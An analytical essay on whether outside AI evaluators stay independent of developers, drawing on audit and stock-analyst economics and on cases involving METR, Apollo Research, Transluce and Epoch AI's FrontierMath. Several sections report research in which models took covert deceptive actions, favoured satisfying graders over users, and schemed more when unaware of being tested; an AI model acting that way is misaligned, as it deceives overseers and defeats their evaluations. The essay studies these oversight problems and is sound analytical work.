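Here π is the surplus from each future round of work, n is the number of rounds, r is the discount rate, and p is the added risk of exclusion from an unwelcome finding. Suppose an AI evaluator expects five more yearly rounds with a developer, each worth $1 million more than the next best use of its staff. At a discount rate of 10%, the five rounds are worth about $3.8 million today. If a critical report raises the risk of exclusion by 20 percentage points, publishing it costs the evaluator about $0.76 million in expectation. If it raises the risk by 2 points, the expected cost is about $76,000.

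Nobody has measured p for AI developers, and the $1 million stands in for things that have no price. Evaluators also don't do this calculation. The pressure would more likely lead them to choose a gentler adjective or not pursue an argument.

The developer also loses if the relationship ends, because it would have to vet and brief a replacement and, after the public pledges of September 2026, explain the change. DeAngelo made the same point about auditors and clients, who can each harm the other by ending the relationship. An established evaluator therefore has some leverage that a new one lacks.

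### A hundred clients or four

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients protect its independence from any one client. If investors learn that an audit firm hid a problem for one client, its approval becomes less valuable to its other clients, who may leave or pay less. A firm with many clients therefore has more to lose by hiding a problem.

Continuing the example, suppose every client is worth $3.8 million to the evaluator. Suppose also that a suppressed finding has a 10% chance of becoming public, and that if it does, the evaluator loses half the value of its other clients. Each other client then adds about $0.19 million to the expected cost of suppressing the finding.

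| Number of clients | Expected cost of publishing | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.76 million | $18.8 million |
| 5 | $0.76 million | $0.76 million |
| 4 | $0.76 million | $0.57 million |

An evaluator with a hundred clients would easily do better by being honest, but one with only four, roughly the number of developers at the frontier, would do slightly better by staying silent. METR lists only five companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

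If the chance of getting caught rises from 10% to 30%, silence costs an evaluator with four clients about $1.7 million, and publishing becomes the cheaper choice again. This is another reason to want evaluators to publish their evidence, as Cotra urges.

DeAngelo's argument also assumes that other clients want an auditor with a reputation for toughness. Companies want one because investors are more likely to trust accounts that a tough auditor has approved. It's less clear that AI developers want a tough evaluator. If METR had been tough on Anthropic, Google might value METR's approval more, or it might decide to share less with METR. If Google would share less, having other clients adds to the pressure on METR to stay quiet.

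Donors may play the role that clients play in DeAngelo's model. If METR had a 10% chance of being caught suppressing a finding, and would then lose half of a sum like the $71 million, suppressing it would cost METR about $3.6 million on average, several times the cost of publishing in the example. But donors support METR partly because it has access to these companies, so losing that access could also reduce its donations.

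### The terms of access

The general worry about collaboration has four premises: the developer controls something the evaluator values, an unwelcome finding puts that at risk, the evaluator adjusts its work in response, and readers can't see the adjustment. Access agreements can strengthen or weaken each premise, and recent agreements differ considerably.

The scope of an assessment is the clearest example of the developer's control. During its six weeks at OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. METR's terms with OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, let METR set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers a single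 training run. Even an unbiased evaluator can produce a favorable assessment if the scope excludes questions that are awkward for the developer.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. The pilot starts in early December, so Transluce will probably be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the second assessment. An unwelcome finding could therefore put the later access at risk. Nothing suggests that OpenAI plans to exploit this, but it is the situation DeAngelo described, in which most of the value lies in the next round.

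Confidentiality makes adjustments harder to see. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer they are working with, and they use a codename. Developers have good reason to insist on this, since a leak could seriously harm them. But fewer colleagues can then challenge a conclusion that is too lenient.

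Transluce faces a stricter rule. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Outside scrutiny may matter most for these models, because the public cannot test them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so at least some people with authority over the company will see them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, so it does not have to rely only on the managers whose work it is judging.

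A developer's right to review a report before publication may or may not include a veto. Anthropic had a veto over the October review of its section on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues say that they made minor changes to wording and method while the company was checking the review, but changed none of their conclusions. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis from METR's later embedded work. This is an improvement, because a veto can influence a report even if the company never uses it. Writers who know that a company can block their report may leave out whatever they expect it to object to, and no record of that would exist.

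Developers can also redact what readers see, though an evaluator can report on the redactions. METR (2026) reviewed all five of Anthropic's redactions in its March 2026 review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, which METR thought appropriate, though it noted that one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security to the label. METR judged that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public much. Readers have to trust that judgement even though METR needs Anthropic's goodwill, but it's better than having only Anthropic's word.

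The right to disclose redactions is the term that helps readers most directly. Under the general approach to risk assessment that METR set out in October 2026, it could tell readers of the November assessment that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether any finding depended significantly on that evidence. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. But a reader who knows that a conclusion depends on redacted evidence can trust that conclusion less.

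The terms for withdrawing from an evaluation are the ones people are least likely to notice. If a company can withdraw before publication without anyone announcing it, the company has something close to a veto over findings about itself. Readers see a report on the companies that stayed and cannot tell whether others left, or why. This also makes an unwelcome finding riskier for the evaluator, who may lose the participant altogether.

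### METR's account of its own compromises

In the pilot that led to its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR let any participating company leave silently at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. METR explained this in a footnote to the executive summary. The footnote is the most direct evidence so far on whether evaluators adjust their work to preserve access, because it comes from the evaluator itself.

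METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected the pilot in several ways. It was one reason METR offered the silent exit. It also led METR to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

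METR had told readers that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In the footnote, METR adds that it decided what counted as important and calls this a subjective judgement. Companies had redacted a number of interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not flag these redactions. The original statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the companies had redacted very little.

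METR doesn't say whether it cut weak, irrelevant claims that flattered the companies as readily as it cut unflattering ones. Cutting both would be ordinary editing, but if METR cut only the unflattering ones, the report favours the companies even though every sentence in it is defensible. METR gave its working relationships as the reason for the cuts, which suggests that it cut unflattering claims more readily, since companies are more likely to object to those.

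Leaving out comparisons between companies probably hurt the public more. Regulators and customers would want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents least well. METR had reason to be careful, because the companies shared different information and a ranking could have been unfair. But comparisons are one of the few ways an outside report can put pressure on a company, and METR left them out partly to keep the companies willing to take part.

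The pilot was still an improvement over earlier arrangements, which had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. This time the participants approved the release of their own non-public information but had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR stands by its conclusions but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

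The silent exit looks a lot like low-balling, because METR was trying to establish a process that companies would agree to repeat and offered them easy terms the first time. But METR gave up some of what the public might have learned, rather than its own money as a low-balling auditor does. The concession may have been worthwhile if the alternative was no report, or a report on two companies instead of four, but it would be harder to defend in a second or third round.

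One reader commented on METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was a fair description in the spring, when companies could ignore outside assessment with few consequences. It became less true once six companies signed the White House accord and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. But each company can still choose its auditor, so a particular evaluator may be as dependent as before.

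### Stock analysts have the same problem

Stock analysts are a closer comparison for this kind of dependence than financial auditors, whose clients pay them and must let them see the books. Analysts work for brokers and banks, forecast companies' profits, and publish recommendations to buy or sell the shares. The companies they cover don't pay them for this research, but executives at those companies choose which analysts to talk to.

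Financial analysts value access to company management highly. Lawrence Brown, Andrew Call, Michael Clement and Nathan Sharp surveyed 365 of them for *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015). The analysts rated private communication with management as more useful for their forecasts than their own primary research or the companies' recent financial filings.

In *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (2006), Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto tested whether companies reward friendly analysts with information. They couldn't observe private conversations, so they used the accuracy of an analyst's profit forecasts, relative to other analysts covering the same company, as a proxy for what the analyst had been told. This relative accuracy improved more after analysts issued more favourable recommendations than after they issued less favourable ones.

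The pattern appeared only before Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule that took effect in October 2000 and stopped companies from giving important information to selected analysts first. This timing supports the explanation based on access, because the rule would have reduced or ended the benefit of favours from management. If analysts had instead both liked a company and forecast it well because they had just studied it closely, the pattern would have continued after the rule.

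William Mayew found that companies could still favour some analysts over others in public. *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (2008) examined the calls on which executives present their results and take questions. Analysts whose existing recommendations were more favourable were more likely to ask a question. Transcripts don't show who was waiting to ask one, so some sceptical analysts may not have tried. But it is hard to see why sceptical analysts would generally have fewer questions than favourable ones.

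These studies are good evidence for the premise that criticism puts access at risk, at least in an industry with thousands of companies. They say much less about whether analysts change their opinions in response. For that, Terence Lim's *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (2001) offers a model in which analysts shade their forecasts upwards to stay on good terms with management, and become more accurate by doing so. The average squared error of a forecast has two parts:

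mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a distant analyst has no bias, but her forecasts scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 cents a share. Her mean squared error is 100. A friendlier analyst raises every forecast by 3 cents, but what he learns from management cuts the scatter to 8 cents. His mean squared error is 9 + 64 = 73, so he is the better forecaster despite his bias. An AI evaluator who works closely with a developer faces the same tradeoff between detection and candour. Lim found that the bias in real forecasts varied across analysts and companies much as the model predicted.

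Investors can correct for this bias because companies announce their actual profits every quarter. After a few years, investors can see that an analyst's forecasts are usually 3 cents too high and subtract the difference. AI evaluators' judgements can rarely be checked this way. If an evaluator says that a model's risk is low and nothing happens, the evaluator may have been right or the developer may have been lucky.

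The comparison with analysts holds best for unpaid evaluators that return to the same developer, since in both cases access is a favour the company can withdraw. However, an analyst who loses access to management can still work from the published accounts, while an evaluator that loses access to an unreleased model has little to work with until its release, and perhaps nothing if the company never releases it. But analysts are easier to replace, because a large company has many of them and can risk offending one, whereas only a few organisations can do what METR or Apollo Research does.

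### Testing while the developer watches

A developer that hosts the model can usually record the evaluator's prompts and the model's answers. The embedded arrangements may let a developer see more, since METR's team at Anthropic works on company equipment and OpenAI provides the devices and infrastructure for Transluce's staff. Access agreements contain extensive protections for the developer's confidential information, but evaluators also have information worth keeping from the developer.

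If a developer trains a model on an evaluator's test questions, even by accident, the model may pass the next evaluation without being any safer. An outside test is therefore useful only while its questions are kept from the developer. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' own alignment benchmarks.

A dispute over a mathematics benchmark shows how hard this is for outsiders to judge. In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and had access to most of the questions and answers. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and there is no evidence that it did. Epoch was also preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. But OpenAI had already announced a striking score on the benchmark, and readers at the time did not know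 about its access.

A developer that can watch the tests also learns which findings are coming. It could prepare a rebuttal, fix the particular fault before publication, or become less helpful as the evaluator approaches something embarrassing. Quick fixes are often good for safety, but they can make a serious general weakness look like a small bug that has already been fixed. Evaluators who know that the developer can read their queries may also avoid lines of inquiry that look hostile, which makes them less likely to detect a problem as well as less likely to report it.

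Evaluators could keep some tests private and run them only once, at the end. A developer could also promise not to read or keep the logs, though an outsider would struggle to verify this. Complete privacy would require running the model on the evaluator's own machines, and developers have good reasons not to hand over their most valuable asset. For example, METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Developers also need to monitor tests in case an agent does real damage. Even a generous agreement is therefore likely to leave evaluators partly dependent on the developer's good behaviour.

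### Whether any evaluator has been shut out

No evaluator is publicly known to have lost access to a frontier developer because of a critical finding. METR's relationship with Anthropic continued after its criticism in May 2026, and its relationship with OpenAI provides evidence at least as strong. METR published its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in August, and its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident in September. In October, METR reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI nonetheless included METR among its embedded evaluators in November and preliminarily agreed to another test of its monitors.

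Apollo Research had a similar experience. By Apollo's account, its earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour satisfying the grader over doing what users or OpenAI's own leaders say they want. That result was very likely unwelcome to OpenAI, but it still invited Apollo back.

The closest thing to a counterexample came in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, another group, said that such limited access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety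 Audit* (2026). Apollo had not yet published any findings from the pilot, so this is a dispute about scope rather than a punishment for criticism.

It does show why an evaluator might accept poor terms. Apollo had already said the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but went ahead. It called the work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, and presumably hoped a good first round would lead to a better second one. An evaluator that valued only the current round would have had less reason to sign.

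The absence of known exclusions is weaker evidence that developers tolerate criticism than it seems, because it could also mean that evaluators are careful never to provoke them. Some exclusions would also be invisible. A company that left METR's spring pilot would have done so silently, and a developer that doesn't invite an evaluator back need not give a reason. The criticisms that developers have tolerated were mostly about reasoning, monitoring or incidents already in the news, and none is known to have stopped a release.

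Apollo's public complaint may be a better test, because Apollo made it early in a four-month pilot, while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation. If OpenAI widens the scope, or invites Apollo back after a critical report, evaluators will have more reason to think they can criticize a developer and keep their access. If it does neither, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the complaint was the cause.

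## Joint research and advice before an evaluation

Guaranteed access would not make an evaluator fully independent. Even if a law required OpenAI to give Apollo Research access regardless of what Apollo published, Apollo would have a reason to judge leniently any part of OpenAI's work that it had helped to produce. This is called the self-review threat, and it arises from the evaluator's own earlier work, even without pressure from the developer.

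In research, the threat arises when an evaluator's verdict depends on whether its earlier work was sound, and admitting otherwise would be embarrassing. Scientists who assess grant proposals have similar problems. UKRI's *Conflicts of interest*, guidance from a British public research funder, defines a conflict as a situation in which someone's other role affects their judgement, could affect it, or appears to. UKRI adds that having a conflict doesn't imply wrongdoing.

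Joint work with AI developers takes at least four forms. An evaluator that writes a paper with a developer has a published result to defend. One that builds a test for a developer wants people to think the test is sound. One that advises on a developer's methods will find it harder to criticize an experiment that followed its advice. One that helped design a safety policy may check whether a company follows the policy without asking whether the policy is good.

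### A joint paper on scheming

Apollo Research was testing OpenAI's models before the two did research together. According to its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before release and published its own paper alongside OpenAI's safety document.

In 2025, they studied a possible remedy for scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports how often models took "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers found such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then trained versions of two OpenAI models to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

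OpenAI did most of the training. Apollo also built training environments and then led the evaluations and the analysis, so it was testing a treatment it had helped make. As a partial safeguard, different researchers, using different methods, built the more than 180 environments in which the team measured the effect.

The trained models did less well on OpenAI's own test, which used prompts representative of real conversations. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that Apollo's was lenient. OpenAI could not fully explain the gap, but suggested that the models may have recognised when they were being tested in some cases. The training had made them more aware of being evaluated, and when researchers removed mentions of evaluation from a model's written reasoning, it schemed more.

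Nobody has shown that this work biased Apollo Research's later findings. In July 2026, Apollo published a study of reward-seeking in which it asked whether a fall in visible misbehaviour means that models are becoming aligned. An evaluator trying to protect its 2025 result would have had little reason to raise that question.

The collaboration also let Apollo do work it could not have done from outside. OpenAI retrained models for the study and gave Apollo limited access to their hidden reasoning during the project. An outside evaluator could have counted covert actions in released models but could not have tested the remedy on them.

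Apollo disclosed the earlier work when it announced its embedded pilot at OpenAI. Two of the four claims it is assessing there, which Mowshowitz quotes, come close to self-review. One is that training did not reward subversion. If OpenAI's current training uses the joint method or something derived from it, Apollo would be judging its own work. The other is that subversive reasoning would be detectable. The 2025 results relied on the assumption that researchers could read and trust the models' reasoning, so Apollo would weaken its own paper if it found that this reasoning can mislead. That would not be very embarrassing, though, because OpenAI had already warned in its account of the study that the field was unprepared for models with opaque reasoning.

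The conflict rules in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) deal mainly with payment and financial interests. They don't mention earlier joint research.

### FrontierMath and its owner

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI, shows what can go wrong when an outside group builds a test for a developer. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI paid for 300 problems and owns them. It could see every problem and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

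Epoch had the mathematicians who wrote the problems sign confidentiality agreements and told them to keep the problems out of email and online editing tools. Many of the mathematicians did not know that OpenAI was paying. Epoch did not mention OpenAI when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support". It acknowledged that OpenAI had access to the problems only in January, after a contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

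Replying to the post, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the work. Epoch later conceded that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring them. The contract therefore explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI, but not why it didn't tell many contributors about the sponsorship.

Besiroglu also wrote that a set of problems OpenAI had not seen let Epoch verify results independently. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing that set and could not yet vouch for OpenAI's score, though he personally believed it. Besiroglu's wording made the score look easier to check than it was. Epoch had reasons to want people to trust the benchmark, since its reputation was at stake and OpenAI had commissioned harder problems from Epoch.

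OpenAI reported that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when other models scored under 2% (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). There are more ordinary explanations for the difference than cheating. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better tools around the model, let it compute for longer, or run a different version of the test, with 180 problems instead of 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had shown the previous December.

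A similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, makes cheating a less likely explanation. OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch got 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. If OpenAI had trained o3-mini on the answers, the model should have done well in Epoch's test too, so the gap is more likely to come from how each organisation ran the test.

A more direct test compares a model's performance on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its performance on those Epoch holds back. Epoch AI published such comparisons for two later models in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems.

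| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained these models on the solutions, they would probably have scored higher in the third column than in the fourth. Only the last row shows this pattern, and Epoch found that difference statistically insignificant. This is decent evidence that OpenAI didn't train the later models on the solutions, but it doesn't show what happened with o3. The samples are also small, and the held-back Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide a modest advantage.

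OpenAI could have gained from its access without training on the problems. Several people who replied to the contractor's post pointed out that a company can run a private copy of a test on many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI staff denied using the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. But rivals could not have used the data this way, because Epoch wasn't giving them the problems.

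Epoch AI's later corrections illustrate that people are poor judges of tests they built themselves. Epoch once knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and, to be conservative, assumed an error rate of 10%. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42%. Nothing suggests that the errors favoured OpenAI, and Epoch deserves credit for publishing them.

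OpenAI's funding got a hard test built, after Epoch AI had approached several other potential funders. But it isn't clear that the money had to come from a developer, since a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported a later benchmark of unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch commits to offering access to that benchmark's answer-checking programs on uniform terms, and to giving no company exclusive access.

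### Advice on gpt-oss

METR contributed much less to OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments and disclosed its part much more fully. Anyone can download and retrain gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and then testing it.

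OpenAI showed a draft of this work to METR and other outside reviewers. METR (2025) reported making 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. In one, METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten the expert baseline, so a misleading result there could have decided whether OpenAI rated the new model as highly dangerous. The test turned out to have been overstating models' performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version.

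OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight. The difference may be the urgent recommendation to give clear criteria for rating a model as highly capable, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary. It disclosed that it had removed one passage at OpenAI's request and had not changed its conclusions. The passage, about OpenAI's response on those same criteria, compared the published paper with an earlier draft. Readers therefore can't see what OpenAI changed on the one urgent point METR thought unresolved.

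METR complained publicly about the thresholds, which suggests that giving advice had not made it timid. The more likely problem is that readers will mistake the advice for approval. METR's tally measures how far OpenAI followed METR's recommendations, not whether the experiments were good enough. OpenAI had also limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was wise. If METR later had to judge that decision, it would rely partly on experiments it had helped to improve.

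Advice had a clear advantage over criticism from a distance because it arrived before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Outsiders can test the weights now, but OpenAI can't take them back.

### Reviewing a policy one helped to invent

In September 2023, METR published a post about what it called responsible scaling policies, under which a developer measures what its models can do and strengthens its safeguards as they become more capable. METR says it "prototyped" this approach and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports, including how Anthropic's models compare with the thresholds in the company's own policy.

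This is a weaker form of self-review than checking one's own experiment. METR contributed a general idea, but Anthropic is responsible for its thresholds and how it applies them. METR can still evaluate Anthropic, just as someone who helped write a building code can still inspect a building.

But METR does have a stake in the code. It can criticise a company for applying its policy badly without hurting its own reputation, but if policies of this kind don't work, METR promoted a bad idea. A biased METR would therefore be likely to blame companies for poor reasoning and avoid criticising the general approach. Its reviews of Anthropic do concentrate on the company's evidence and reasoning, but an unbiased reviewer of a single report would probably do the same, so we can't tell from the reviews whether METR is biased.

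METR's other publications are more informative. In January 2025, METR argued that testing models before public release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, although such testing was a large part of its work. This shows that METR can criticise an approach in which it has invested, though not that it would be as critical of safety policies.

The early work also helped later reviewers. Because Anthropic had published its own thresholds, METR could say in November that the company had plausibly crossed one, rather than only that AI research there was accelerating.

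### When the inventor is the best critic

When an evaluator and a developer invent a safeguard together, someone must then decide whether it works. The inventors know which parts they rushed and which tests they never ran, so barring them from the evaluation would exclude the people most likely to find many of the flaws. But they may also share assumptions behind the design without realizing it, and would then be unlikely to test them.

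Suppose, for example, that the safeguard has 100 flaws, of which 60 are mistakes in execution and 40 come from wrong assumptions. The inventors find 90% of the mistakes but only 10% of the wrong assumptions, for a total of 58 flaws. Outsiders find 40% of each, for a total of 40. The inventors could withhold almost a third of the flaws they find and still tell the public about as many as the outsiders would.

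However, the inventors miss 36 of the 40 wrong assumptions, and these may be the most dangerous flaws. If a safeguard relies on reading a model's reasoning and the reasoning is misleading, fixing mistakes in the monitoring software won't help much. If the inventors and the outsiders search independently, they find about 75 flaws between them. A second team that shared the inventors' assumptions would add much less.

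The inventors of a safeguard should help look for its flaws, but they shouldn't have the final say on whether it is good enough. For Apollo's 2025 method, Apollo would help identify where the training is most likely to fail, but someone else would decide whether OpenAI can rely on it.

### Remedies short of a ban

The US bans auditors from providing some other services to the companies they audit. A similar ban on joint research between AI developers and their evaluators would have prevented the anti-scheming study, and there are milder remedies.

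The easiest safeguard is to keep the people who did the joint work off the evaluation. This removes any personal attachment to the result, but Apollo's reputation still depends on its paper, whoever does the evaluation. In a small organisation, the same leaders may also oversee both teams. Strict separation also keeps the evaluators from using what the researchers learned. A better version would let the evaluators question the researchers but write the conclusions themselves.

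Evaluators can also preregister a test by committing in advance to the method and to what would count as failure. This makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards. But a private commitment does little to help outsiders, as OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss show. METR suggested that developers could at least show updated thresholds to outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. Preregistration also can't fix a badly chosen test. If Apollo and OpenAI had committed in advance to the covert-action measure alone, they would have reported a thirtyfold improvement and might never have run the test that showed a much smaller one.

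Evaluators can withhold benchmark questions from the developer. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch did this when it tested an AI system for research mathematicians. Epoch's staff entered the problems and retrieved the answers themselves, and the developers could not watch the system work. Withholding the questions protects against leaks and against developers tuning a system to the test, but not against errors in the questions.

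Outside replication is the most convincing remedy because it can expose a bias that nobody suspected, but it is also the hardest to arrange. When Epoch's result for o3 was far below OpenAI's, outsiders could not tell how much of the difference came from the model, the tools or the problems. To repeat the anti-scheming study properly, another group would need the retrained models and their hidden reasoning, which only OpenAI can provide. Rival developers are one possible source of replication, since they have a strong incentive to find faults. OpenAI says it has tried exchanging safety evaluations with another laboratory, using some of the scheming tests from the joint study.

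Apollo could combine two of these remedies in its pilot with little extra work. Before it reports its findings, it could publish what evidence would lead it to reject the claim that subversive reasoning is detectable. METR, which is also due to examine OpenAI's training, could then check that one claim independently.

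## Paid work for the developer and rules that bar it

Apollo Research's joint study with OpenAI gave Apollo a published result to defend. An evaluator that sells services to a developer has income to lose, and may also have its own work to defend. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so the risk of losing income hardly applies to it yet. But in September 2026, Anthropic said it would pay Accenture to evaluate its models from the inside. Accenture, a consulting firm, already earns money by helping other businesses use those models.

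Accountants have long faced this problem. Audit firms used to sell their audit clients a wide range of other services, such as tax advice, computer systems and management consulting. The US and the European Union now bar auditors from selling many of these services to the companies they audit. The US ban followed the collapse of Enron.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was an energy trading company. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Late the next year, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997, largely by leaving certain partnerships out of its accounts. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

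Andersen charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on two groups of those partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees, according to an investigation for Enron's board led by the law school dean William Powers. Andersen's auditors were therefore judging whether Enron had correctly accounted for partnerships that it had paid their own firm to advise on.

Andersen's partners also considered Enron's fees when a group of them met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email about the meeting, which congressional investigators later made public, they thought the fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept the client. Soon afterwards, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from Enron matters. Enron had complained about him.

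Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a firm with so many other clients should not have risked its reputation for one of them, but the career of the partner in charge of the Enron audit depended largely on that one client. The scandal destroyed Andersen. Clients deserted it, and in June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little was left of the firm.

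Enron is weaker evidence against consulting by auditors than its fame suggests. The $25 million audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy. Enron's mix of fees was also ordinary. Nonaudit work made up 52% of what it paid Andersen, and the average in large samples of US companies at the time was roughly half, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. If that mix usually corrupted auditors, many more companies should have had accounting scandals like Enron's.

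### A private way to punish an auditor

Auditors want to keep their clients even if they sell them nothing but audits. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *Understanding Enron* (2002) that consulting makes auditors less independent because it gives clients an easier way to put pressure on them. A US public company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it, and investors may suspect a quarrel over the accounts. But the company can give its auditor less consulting work without anyone noticing.

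Suppose an audit firm makes $1 million a year from auditing a client and another $1 million from advising it. The client can threaten the audit fee only by threatening a public break with the firm, but it can cut the advisory fee by a tenth this year and another tenth next year, and the firm will understand why.

AI developers could do the same. Anthropic or OpenAI could buy less consulting from an evaluator than the year before without having to explain why publicly.

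Consulting may also teach auditors things that improve the audit, so theory alone can't settle whether it does more harm than good.

### What the fee data showed

Large-scale tests became possible in February 2001, when a new rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, required public companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. When the SEC drafted the rule, it relied on data suggesting that just over a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditor. In the first disclosures, the figure was above 95%.

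Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson used these disclosures in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Quality* (2002). They studied 3,074 companies outside the financial sector and looked for signs that managers had adjusted profits to please investors. One such sign is a profit that exactly matches analysts' forecasts or beats them by a cent a share, because managers about to fall just short of a forecast have a strong reason to raise the reported profit slightly.

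Companies that paid their auditors more for other services were more likely to meet or just beat the forecast and less likely to fall just short. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, moving a typical company from the lowest quarter of the sample to the highest, ranked by other services' share of its fees, raised its chance of meeting or just beating the forecast by 8%. Companies that paid more for other services also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of profit that a statistical model of normal accounting can't explain. A third test found no link between fees and small increases in reported profit over the previous year.

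Nelson thought the third test had failed because investors at the time cared mostly about analysts' forecasts. This explanation is plausible, but she offered it after seeing the result. She also said that the study could not rule out benefits from knowledge transfer, but that the harm seemed to outweigh them on average.

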